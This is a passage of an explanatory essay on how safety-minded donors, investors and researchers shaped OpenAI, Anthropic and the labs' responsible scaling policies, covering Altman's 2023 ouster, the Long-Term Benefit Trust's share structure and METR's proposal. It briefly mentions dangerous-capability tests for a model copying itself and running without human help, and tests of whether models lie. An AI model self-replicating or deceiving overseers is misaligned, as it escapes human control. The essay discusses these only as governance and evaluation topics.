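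These accounts come from people who helped remove Altman and had reason to justify it, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used some of the testimony to attack Altman's credibility. The accounts agree, however, that the directors acted mainly because they thought Altman was misleading them. Misleading a board is still a safety problem, because a board cannot oversee safety if it does not know what the company is testing or releasing. But two of the most important complainants, Sutskever and Murati, were executives whose positions at the company had nothing to do with the grant, so the quarrel was not simply between cautious directors and a reckless chief executive.

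### Why the power to dismiss him failed

On 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Brockman then resigned from the company. The directors had the legal right to make both decisions, and OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on the non-profit's board and could not overrule it. Within five days, the directors had agreed to take Altman back.

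The directors' announcement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. The next day a senior executive told staff that the decision had nothing to do with safety, finances or wrongdoing. The directors had Sutskever's documents but did not publish them. Doing so would have exposed the executives who had confided in them and might have led to a lawsuit. Employees therefore had to choose between a chief executive most of them liked and four directors who would not say what he had done. Moskovitz later said, while discussing another scandal, that it is very hard to remove someone from power without "smoking guns", and gave Altman as a recent example.

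The dismissal also threatened an upcoming sale of employees' shares to investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms without Altman, and some employees expected to make millions of dollars from it.

On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory there, and the company said it would match the pay of anyone who followed them from OpenAI. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had extensive rights to use its technology, so a team that moved could have continued much of the same work. More than 750 OpenAI employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of a report by The Verge.

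Suppose Priya, an engineer at OpenAI, has shares she could sell for $2 million. The sale goes ahead if Altman returns, but the shares may become almost worthless if he stays away and most of her colleagues leave. She risks very little by signing the letter because she has another job at the same pay. She has good reason to sign whether she admires Altman, only wants the money, or knows nothing about the quarrel and expects everyone else to sign. The 750 signatures therefore made the threat credible, but they are weak evidence that the staff had considered the directors' reasons and rejected them.

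The directors also lost the executives they had relied on. They made Murati interim chief executive. She privately supported the board's decision but was also in touch with Altman about his possible return. Fortune (2026) reports that jurors at the trial saw a text exchange in which Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he and Murati both signed the letter.

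The remaining directors could keep Altman out only by risking losing the company to Microsoft, where the non-profit would have had no authority over what the researchers built. When executives warned Toner that the company might collapse, she reportedly replied that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Her reply makes sense if the mission is to protect humanity and the company has become dangerous, but much less so if the same people would continue their work at Microsoft. Under the agreement, Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

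A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the directors had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board. The directors might have done better to wait until after the share sale, speak to Microsoft first and prepare a statement with evidence. But each step would have given Altman more time to learn of the plan and organise against it.

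### Whether the grant did good

Critics questioned the price of the seat within weeks of the announcement. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's public support rather than the $30 million, which was small compared with the billion dollars it had been promised. He reasoned that people deciding a year later where to put their money or careers would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take this as an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

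One reader objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it did not need anyone's endorsement. Another pointed out that a pledge of a billion dollars did not mean OpenAI had the money. The second reader was right, since the grant turned out to be about 22 per cent of all donations, more than seven times the share Hoffman had assumed. This weakens his argument about legitimacy, because OpenAI had a good reason to want the money. But he had already argued that if the money did matter to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

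Moskovitz denies that the grant sped OpenAI up. After looking through correspondence from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that OpenAI would almost certainly have got started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money and created its for-profit company sooner, or that other donors would have given more. He even hoped that the grant had slowed things down. He said Altman did not need to sell a seat and had invited Open Philanthropy casually, with "no worries if not".

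Altman's later testimony about the shortage of cash somewhat weakens the view that OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere. Investors might well have paid for its research in 2018, but they had much less evidence to judge it by than after its language models began to attract attention. One critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance each time of a result that makes the company well known. A lab with $105 million would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one such result, and an extra $30 million would raise that to about 74 per cent. These percentages are only an illustration, and the grant's effect would be smaller if someone else would have supplied the missing money. Moskovitz, who had sat on the board of Vicarious, replied that in his experience labs could raise money with a good story and small signs of progress, without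 a spectacular result.

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2023, ten months before OpenAI's board crisis. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that people could reasonably argue about whether OpenAI had been good for the world. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also said that much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants. He could have been biased in either direction, because he had reasons both to defend his own decision and to think badly of his wife's former employer.

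Some supporters thought the grant had proved worthwhile in July 2023, when OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

Critics also say that Open Philanthropy gave up the seat too easily and should have fought to keep people worried about AI risk on the board. It probably had little leverage, because Karnofsky's conflict of interest was real, the grant had ended, and OpenAI could by then raise money from investors. A written right to name his successor would have helped, but Open Philanthropy would have had to ask for it in 2017, when OpenAI was short of donors. In any case, Toner's appointment kept someone with similar concerns on the board. Altman's dismissal needed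 four votes and got exactly four, so it would have failed if one of his allies had held her seat.

If the grant led to Toner's appointment, it helped produce the most serious attempt by any frontier lab's board to control its chief executive. The attempt left OpenAI's board with fewer directors close to the safety community than before. A critic can fairly call this a poor return on $30 million. But for several days nobody knew whether Altman would return, and if he hadn't, many of the same critics would probably have called the grant a bargain. Open Philanthropy's original judgement is easier to fault for its choice of advisers and its failure to secure lasting rights than for the outcome of one very close contest.

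### Christiano joins the board

In September 2026 OpenAI's non-profit, called the OpenAI Foundation since the company's 2025 restructuring, appointed Christiano to its board. He joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI and became a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. He is also a senior adviser at the American government's centre for AI standards, where he will stay out of all matters that concern OpenAI.

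In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also addressed the worry Hoffman had raised in 2017, writing that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

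OpenAI did not need a grant to give him a seat, because by 2026 it had other reasons to want a respected safety researcher, including its commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those commitments, the safety committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model. The published terms of the 2017 grant did not give Karnofsky that power.

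## Safety-minded investors and control rights at Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's grant gave it a say at OpenAI for about as long as OpenAI needed donors. Anthropic sold shares, which offered people worried about AI a more lasting position. A shareholder can stay as long as the company exists, usually has a vote, and makes money if the company succeeds. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds, mostly from investors connected with effective altruism or AI safety.

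### Why people who fear AI invest in it

Jaan Tallinn, who had already invested in DeepMind, has explained his reasons for investing in AI companies more often than anyone else in his position. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". On this view, AI companies will find money somewhere, so it is better for it to come from people who won't press them to hurry. He told the podcast Manifold that an investor also has a voice in the company. According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he once said he invests in AI firms just to be there and talk to people, which should let him learn early what they are planning. In an online discussion, he said his general policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

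It is hard for an investor to both displace less careful investors and gain influence over the company. If plenty of others would have bought the shares, Tallinn's purchase does little to speed the company up, but the company also has little reason to listen to him. He can ask for a lot in return if it badly needs his money, but he is then responsible for much of what it builds. He told Manifold's host, Steve Hsu, that he always stays a small investor to avoid accelerating the companies. When Hsu asked whether he visited Anthropic and told Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try because it wouldn't work.

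Giving the returns away requires no influence over the company. Tallinn argues that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are worth most. Suppose $10 million in AI shares becomes $100 million if progress is fast and $5 million if it is slow, while an ordinary fund turns the same money into $20 million either way. If the chance of fast progress is 15 per cent, the shares are worth $19.25 million on average, slightly less than the fund. But if each dollar does twice as much good when progress is fast, the shares do as much good on average as about $34 million donated when progress is slow, compared with $23 million for the fund.

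However, the donor has to be able to sell the shares in time. Tallinn concedes that his policy does not work well if powerful AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. Even after Anthropic went public in November 2026, the usual restrictions on early shareholders barred him from selling for some months.

### The first two rounds

Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A, its first large sale of shares, in May 2021. Tallinn led the round. Dustin Moskovitz joined on Karnofsky's advice, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit that later became Polaris Ventures. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's value in that round at $623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives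 PitchBook's figure of $461 million. If the lower figure leaves out the new money, the investors got about a fifth of the company by either estimate.

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety before they raised the Series A, so the investment cannot explain why they cared about it. Tallinn had met Amodei through MIRI years earlier. Semafor reports that he contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company, while CzechCrunch reports that the founders approached him. Either way, they already agreed about safety. Tallinn believes that venture capitalists would have invested the same amount, perhaps at a better price for the founders, but that the founders did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, the first round excluded investors who did not care about safety mainly because the founders chose to exclude them.

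Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board. He wanted a director he trusted to represent his concerns, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, who had moved to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. The Series A documents also provided for a committee that would begin electing directors in 2023. This committee grew into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research do not appear to have received board seats.

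By 2023 Tallinn thought he had achieved too little by speaking up. Anthropic had not signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, which he supported, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn said. He credited Anthropic with delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns, but he did not claim to have caused the delay. He would not say what he and Amodei had discussed, so it is also hard to tell whether investing helped him learn anything early.

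Anthropic's second round, in 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led it, and his exchange, FTX, supplied $500 million. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX provided 71 per cent of the money raised across both rounds, but according to Tallinn its shares carried no votes, so it had no formal say in the company.

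FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and prosecutors later showed that Bankman-Fried had paid for investments with his customers' deposits. The people running the bankruptcy sold the Anthropic stake, by then about 8 per cent of the company, in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the proceeds as $884 million, but that was for roughly two-thirds of the shares, and the rest sold for about $450 million. The largest buyer was owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund with no particular connection to AI safety. So if Bankman-Fried's investment had kept out investors who cared less about safety, such investors could still buy in two years later.

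None of the proceeds from FTX's stake went to AI safety, because they belonged to its creditors. A plan to donate investment returns depends on the reliability of whoever holds the shares. If FTX had kept the stake and later funding rounds had diluted it to 2 per cent, it would have been worth around $30 billion when Anthropic went public.

### How an early stake shrinks

When a company issues new shares, it dilutes existing holders, who keep the same number of shares but own a smaller fraction of the company. Tallinn told Äripäev in 2025 that several rounds had heavily diluted his investment firm's stake in Anthropic. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the company's filings do not name shareholders with less than 5 per cent who sold nothing in the offering. The best figures for Tallinn are therefore Forbes estimates, reported by CzechCrunch, that he has invested about $60 million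 in total and now holds 1.15 per cent.

His $60 million would have bought 9.6 per cent of the company if he had invested all of it in the first round, at a valuation of $623 million. He invested some of it in the second round, presumably at a higher price, so his actual share was smaller. Later rounds therefore reduced it by at most seven-eighths. His remaining shares were still worth $15.6 billion at the offering price of $83, about 260 times what he had paid.

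Amazon and Google account for only part of the dilution. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that they would own 14.7 and 13.7 per cent after the offering, or 28.4 per cent together. If they had been the only new shareholders, a holder with 9.6 per cent would still have 6.9 per cent. Venture funds, employees and buyers in the offering account for most of the remaining dilution.

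Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so their investments reduced Tallinn's share of the profits but not his share of the vote. The seven co-founders reduced his vote when they gave a single special share, which they control, 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder would own about 240 million ordinary shares after the offering, carrying 1.6 per cent of the total vote. At $83 a share, Tallinn's stake comes to about 188 million shares. If these are all ordinary voting shares, he has around 1.3 per cent of the vote, and he would have about 2.5 per cent without the founders' special share.

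Amazon and Google probably have more influence over Anthropic than their formal voting rights suggest, because both also supply it with computing power and could slow its research. Tallinn has no such leverage, and after the first round his best hope of lasting influence was the committee in the Series A documents.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stockholders can normally elect, remove and sue a company's directors, so directors have good reason to put profit first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which allows its directors to weigh the public's interests against profit. But the public cannot remove directors who ignore those interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as a way to fill this gap by making most directors answerable to people with no financial stake in the company.

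The Trust has five trustees and holds a special share, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, who oversee the company in the usual way. It could choose one of the five directors in late 2023, and Anthropic planned to raise this to a majority within four years. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to Anthropic (2026).

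Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, a company spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). To remove Amodei, they would have to appoint directors willing to do it. This makes a sudden crisis less likely. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. But the pressure that defeated OpenAI's directors remains possible, because Anthropic's employees also own valuable shares and could threaten to leave.

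Several of the first trustees came from effective altruism or charities close to it:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had been managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has recommended to donors.
- Zachary Robinson ran the American branch of Effective Ventures, the group to which the Centre for Effective Altruism belonged, and later the Centre itself.
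- Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center.
- Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

Only Shah remains. Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms by January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. The other trustees in 2026 included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. They know a great deal about government and finance, but little in their careers indicates what they think about losing control of AI. The directors the Trust has appointed include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, who runs a software company. None of these appointees is as close to Tallinn's views as Muehlhauser was when he was a director. The Trust still has its formal powers,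 but its ties to the movement that supplied Anthropic's first funding are now much weaker.

### How the Trust can lose its powers

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the Trust, describes three ways to change the Trust's rules. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, as a failsafe if the Trust used its powers badly. The required majority grows over time, as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful.

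*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that outsiders could not judge the Trust without knowing how large a majority of stockholders could abolish it. If a modest majority could do so, trustees who wanted to keep the Trust would have to avoid annoying investors. The post also noted that the company and some groups of stockholders can enforce the Trust agreement, with no public explanation of what this allows them to do. The criticism was fair at the time, although secrecy about a rule is not evidence that the rule is weak. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online reference page checked by an AI model, gives one threshold as 75 per cent of the vote until November 2025, excluding non-voting preferred shares. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that found a supermajority of investors could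 still end the arrangement.

Anthropic's prospectus, the S-1 filing that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public, gave more detail that autumn. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares, which separate control from ownership.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Part of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
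| F | Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders control | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three, who are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director the company had not yet named. Since Class F has more votes than all of Class A, the founders effectively choose these three. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of its seven members control its vote. The founders' special voting power begins to lapse only when two or fewer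 founders or their successors remain.

On paper, the trustees would win a boardroom dispute with the founders over safety. Their four directors could vote to hold back a model or replace Amodei, and the founders could not remove them. But the founders would win a shareholder vote on a merger. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a warning in the prospectus that the interests of the Trust, the founders and other shareholders may differ.

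The founders' voting power matters most if shareholders can still abolish the Trust. Their special share and their own Class A shares together give the seven about 61 per cent of the general vote. If the old 75 per cent threshold applied and counted every vote, outside shareholders could not abolish the Trust without the founders, while the founders would need only about 35 per cent of the outside votes. A higher threshold would make abolition harder for the founders, and a rule that excluded their special share would make it much harder. Still, the new structure probably protects the Trust better from impatient investors than from the founders, whom the Trust is supposed to oversee.

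The safety-minded investors can claim some credit for the Trust, because they agreed to its forerunner when they bought their shares. But Anthropic says it had been developing the structure since it was founded, and its founders had seen how OpenAI was run, so they might well have created something similar even if their investors had been ordinary ones. Later investors also bargained for representation. When Anthropic created Class T in 2023, it added a board seat that investors from that round onwards could fill.

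### Did safety money speed up the race?

When Tallinn invested, he saw the main objection, which was that another competitor could make everyone move faster. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". Around that time he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI, partly because he worried about appearing to approve of Anthropic. Two years later he called Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but said of building such systems, "I'm not sure if anyone should be".

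Tallinn's main defence is that Anthropic would have found the money anyway. Fundraising by other young AI companies gives this some support. In 2022 Cohere raised about $125 million, Adept about $65 million and Inflection, co-founded by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, about $225 million, mostly from ordinary investors. Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3, so they could probably have raised their first $124 million from such investors too. The defence is weaker for the second round, which was more than twice as large as Inflection's and came almost entirely from FTX. If money from the movement sped Anthropic up, Bankman-Fried's probably did so more than Tallinn's.

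By May 2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME. This was far more than it had raised in its early rounds. Safety-minded investors therefore cannot have determined how much Anthropic eventually spent, but they may have affected how soon it had a model that Amazon and Google wanted to back. A delay of even a year might have left Anthropic well behind, or it might have led the founders to accept venture capital and move faster. Some founders might also have stayed at OpenAI, which would then have moved faster.

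Anthropic has a different reply, which does not depend on whether others would have funded it. As Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains, the company believes that leading on safety requires building advanced models. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions. This would justify the investment even if it made Anthropic grow faster, provided that rivals copied the precautions more than they rushed to keep up. Critics answer that rivals can see a powerful product immediately but may take years to copy a costly precaution, if they copy it at all.

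Wei Dai, a computer scientist well known in the rationalist community, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. When later asked whether he regretted giving up a return of about 350 times his money, he said he did not, partly because he found it hard to identify anyone who could spend the money without a serious risk of making things worse. His answer challenges the plan to give the returns away, which depends on donors knowing how to use the money well.

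Dai's refusal made no visible difference to Anthropic, which fits Tallinn's view that one investor can do little by staying out. But Tallinn accepts that the criticism is fair if he judges a policy followed by many similar people rather than a single purchase. If every investor worried about AI had refused in 2021, Anthropic would have lost the endorsements that Tallinn thinks may have helped it recruit. Dai doubts that people's choices are linked closely enough for this argument to work. Tallinn, whose investment is worth $15.6 billion, has said that when he imagines a world in which he declined, it is not obviously better.

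Critics also worry that owning shares will make people reluctant to speak out. This does not seem to have happened to Tallinn, who told Manifold that the labs' most advanced experiments were "completely reckless", but others may have kept quiet without anyone noticing.

### Safety funds and shareholder resolutions

A few venture funds now invest much smaller sums in companies that could make AI safer. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, started the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025, which offers start-ups $100,000 each. Tallinn's first round at Anthropic would have paid for more than 1,200 such investments. These funds mostly back start-ups that make testing, security and monitoring tools, so they don't get a vote at the frontier labs and can influence them only through the products those start-ups sell to the labs.

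Larger investors have also put money into safety, though not necessarily because they fear AI. Menlo Ventures, which owns a large stake in Anthropic, led a $50 million round in 2025 for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Such research can also make the models work better. In 2024 Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion from firms including Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has ridiculed fears that AI will kill everyone.

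Shareholders of the large technology companies have used resolutions, which are usually not binding, to ask for changes at annual meetings. At Microsoft in December 2023, about 21 per cent of the votes supported a request by the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals in 2024 won about 17 per cent at Meta and 18 per cent at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Support was higher at Apple in February 2024, where about 37 per cent backed a request by the American union federation AFL-CIO for a report on the company's use of AI and the ethical guidelines it followed.

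These are respectable results for resolutions that management opposed, but the resolutions concerned misinformation, workers and disclosure. Many supporters may never have heard Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's argument, so the votes are weak evidence that concern about losing control of AI has spread to ordinary shareholders. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' extra votes let them defeat almost any proposal. Anthropic's new shareholders face the same obstacle. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' special voting power covers shareholder proposals generally, so a resolution asking Anthropic to stop building more powerful models would need support from at least four of the seven founders to pass.

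## Research organisations and the labs' safety policies

METR has influenced the frontier labs by proposing a safety policy for them to adopt and by testing their models, though it has no shares in the labs or seats on their boards. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it proposed that every developer publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which requires stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic adopted one that September, and governments were soon asking other companies to do the same.

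### From METR's proposal to Anthropic's policy

The proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), has five parts. A developer names the capabilities that its current safeguards could not handle, the safeguards each one would require, and the tests that would give early warning. It also undertakes to pause if the capabilities arrive before the safeguards, and gives outsiders a way to check that it is complying. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to block such requests reliably before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. Before building similar models, it would also need security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model.

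METR hoped to win over both people who wanted to halt AI and people who thought it too early to worry, because both groups could agree in advance on what evidence would justify a pause. It did not expect voluntary policies to be enough and saw them partly as practice for regulation.

Although Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework behind it when announcing the policy. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) also thanked the group for "substantial advice and collaboration". These statements come from the company that was influenced, and the policy's content supports them. One of the two capabilities that would move a model up to the next danger level was an early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. ARC Evals specialised in testing for this,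 and Anthropic consulted the group on the test. A company working alone might well have started with biological weapons and hacking and left out self-replication.

However, ARC Evals had fairly close ties to Anthropic. METR credited Christiano with much of the idea, and he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had helped METR develop and pitch the idea. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI partly over safety and would probably have written some rules without METR. METR therefore influenced the form of the policy more than Anthropic's decision to have one.

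Anthropic added a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but pose no real risk of catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase that risk, and Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 until it reached ASL-3.

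The policy also addressed the risk that a model in training would cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power, a measure that also counts better methods, grew fourfold. It intended the tests to give warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which the danger begins. If the danger begins at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, a model passes a test at 99 units and is next tested at 396, which is late but still below 600. Anthropic would then pause unless the safeguards were ready. It later admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish this margin, because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely.

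METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy differed most over competitors, and on paper Anthropic went further than METR had asked. METR suggested that a developer's policy might include an exception in case others rushed ahead. The developer could continue after trying everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that this was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Otherwise Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting".

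### How the policies spread

Britain, which was preparing an international summit on AI safety at the time, asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI said it was working on a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which it published in December 2023 as its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue to develop one only if the risk was high or lower. OpenAI kept METR's approach of tying consequences to test results but replaced Anthropic's levels with separate scores for different dangers, including persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

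Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", included a group for models that act autonomously. DeepMind made a weaker promise than Anthropic had. If a model came near a threshold before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind could pause development or release, but it could also respond in other ways, such as designing more precise tests.

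Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In eight months, METR's proposal had become an international commitment, although the companies chose their own thresholds and nobody could penalise them for missing the deadline.

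Legislators then made safety frameworks compulsory. The European Union's rules for the most capable models, which began to apply in August 2025, expect developers to have one. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow one since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. SB 53 does not prescribe the thresholds or require a pause, so a company can comply more easily by committing to less. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company now meets such requirements through separate compliance documents.

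MarketNews, in a Russian summary of an Anthropic announcement, credits the company's policy with spurring OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt similar ones and with influencing all three laws. The order of events is consistent with this claim, but Anthropic has an interest in making it. Karnofsky argues, believably, that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do because they care a great deal about feasibility. He also accepts that no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

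### Companies with weaker ties

If personal ties to the safety community led companies to adopt these policies, companies without such ties should have adopted them late or not at all. The table compares six developers from 2023 to early 2025. It excludes later years because once the laws applied to everyone, having a policy was evidence only of legal compliance.

| Developer | First policy | Ties to the safety community | Outside pressure at the time |
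|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Founders, investors and trustees | British summit approaching, no legal duty |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Early donors, researchers and former directors | British request for policies |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Founders and an early investor | Seoul summit four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | Few | Deadline agreed at Seoul |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Musk, and an adviser who runs the Center for AI Safety | Deadline agreed at Seoul |
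| Zhipu (China) | None by the February 2025 deadline | Few | Deadline agreed at Seoul |

The three companies with the closest ties to the advocates published safety policies first. But Meta, whose chief AI scientist thought the fear of extinction was exaggerated, published one about a week before the Paris summit. Amazon and Microsoft, which also had few ties to the advocates, published theirs at around the same time. The obvious explanation for the timing is the deadline the companies had agreed with governments. Companies therefore did not need ties to the advocates to adopt a policy. The promise to governments was not enough on its own, since only about ten of the sixteen companies that made it had published a policy by roughly the deadline.

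Ties to research organisations may have mattered more for what the policies covered. Meta's first policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not losing control of AI, the danger that had worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom most. xAI's final version did cover loss of control, and its measures included a test of whether models lie, which the Center for AI Safety had helped design. But Musk had feared losing control of AI for over a decade, so he may have wanted the policy to cover it regardless of who advised him.

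There is a similar contrast in China between DeepSeek and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 it joined other Chinese companies in domestic pledges on testing and transparency, which set no thresholds for halting development. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework that did set such thresholds. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation in regular contact with safety researchers abroad. The evidence is weak because it comes from one laboratory, and Chinese companies are also subject to different AI regulation.

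The policies therefore spread mainly through governments, but they were based on an idea from METR and its allies. METR influenced Meta indirectly, even if nobody at Meta had ever spoken to it. Without METR, officials might have asked for something else, such as limits on the computing power used in training, or made a less specific request.

Publishing a policy is also an easy standard to meet. Longterm Wiki reports that 20 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, but that SaferAI, a non-profit that rates the frameworks, gave the main ones only 1.9 to 2.2 out of 5 for specificity.

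### What the policy did inside Anthropic

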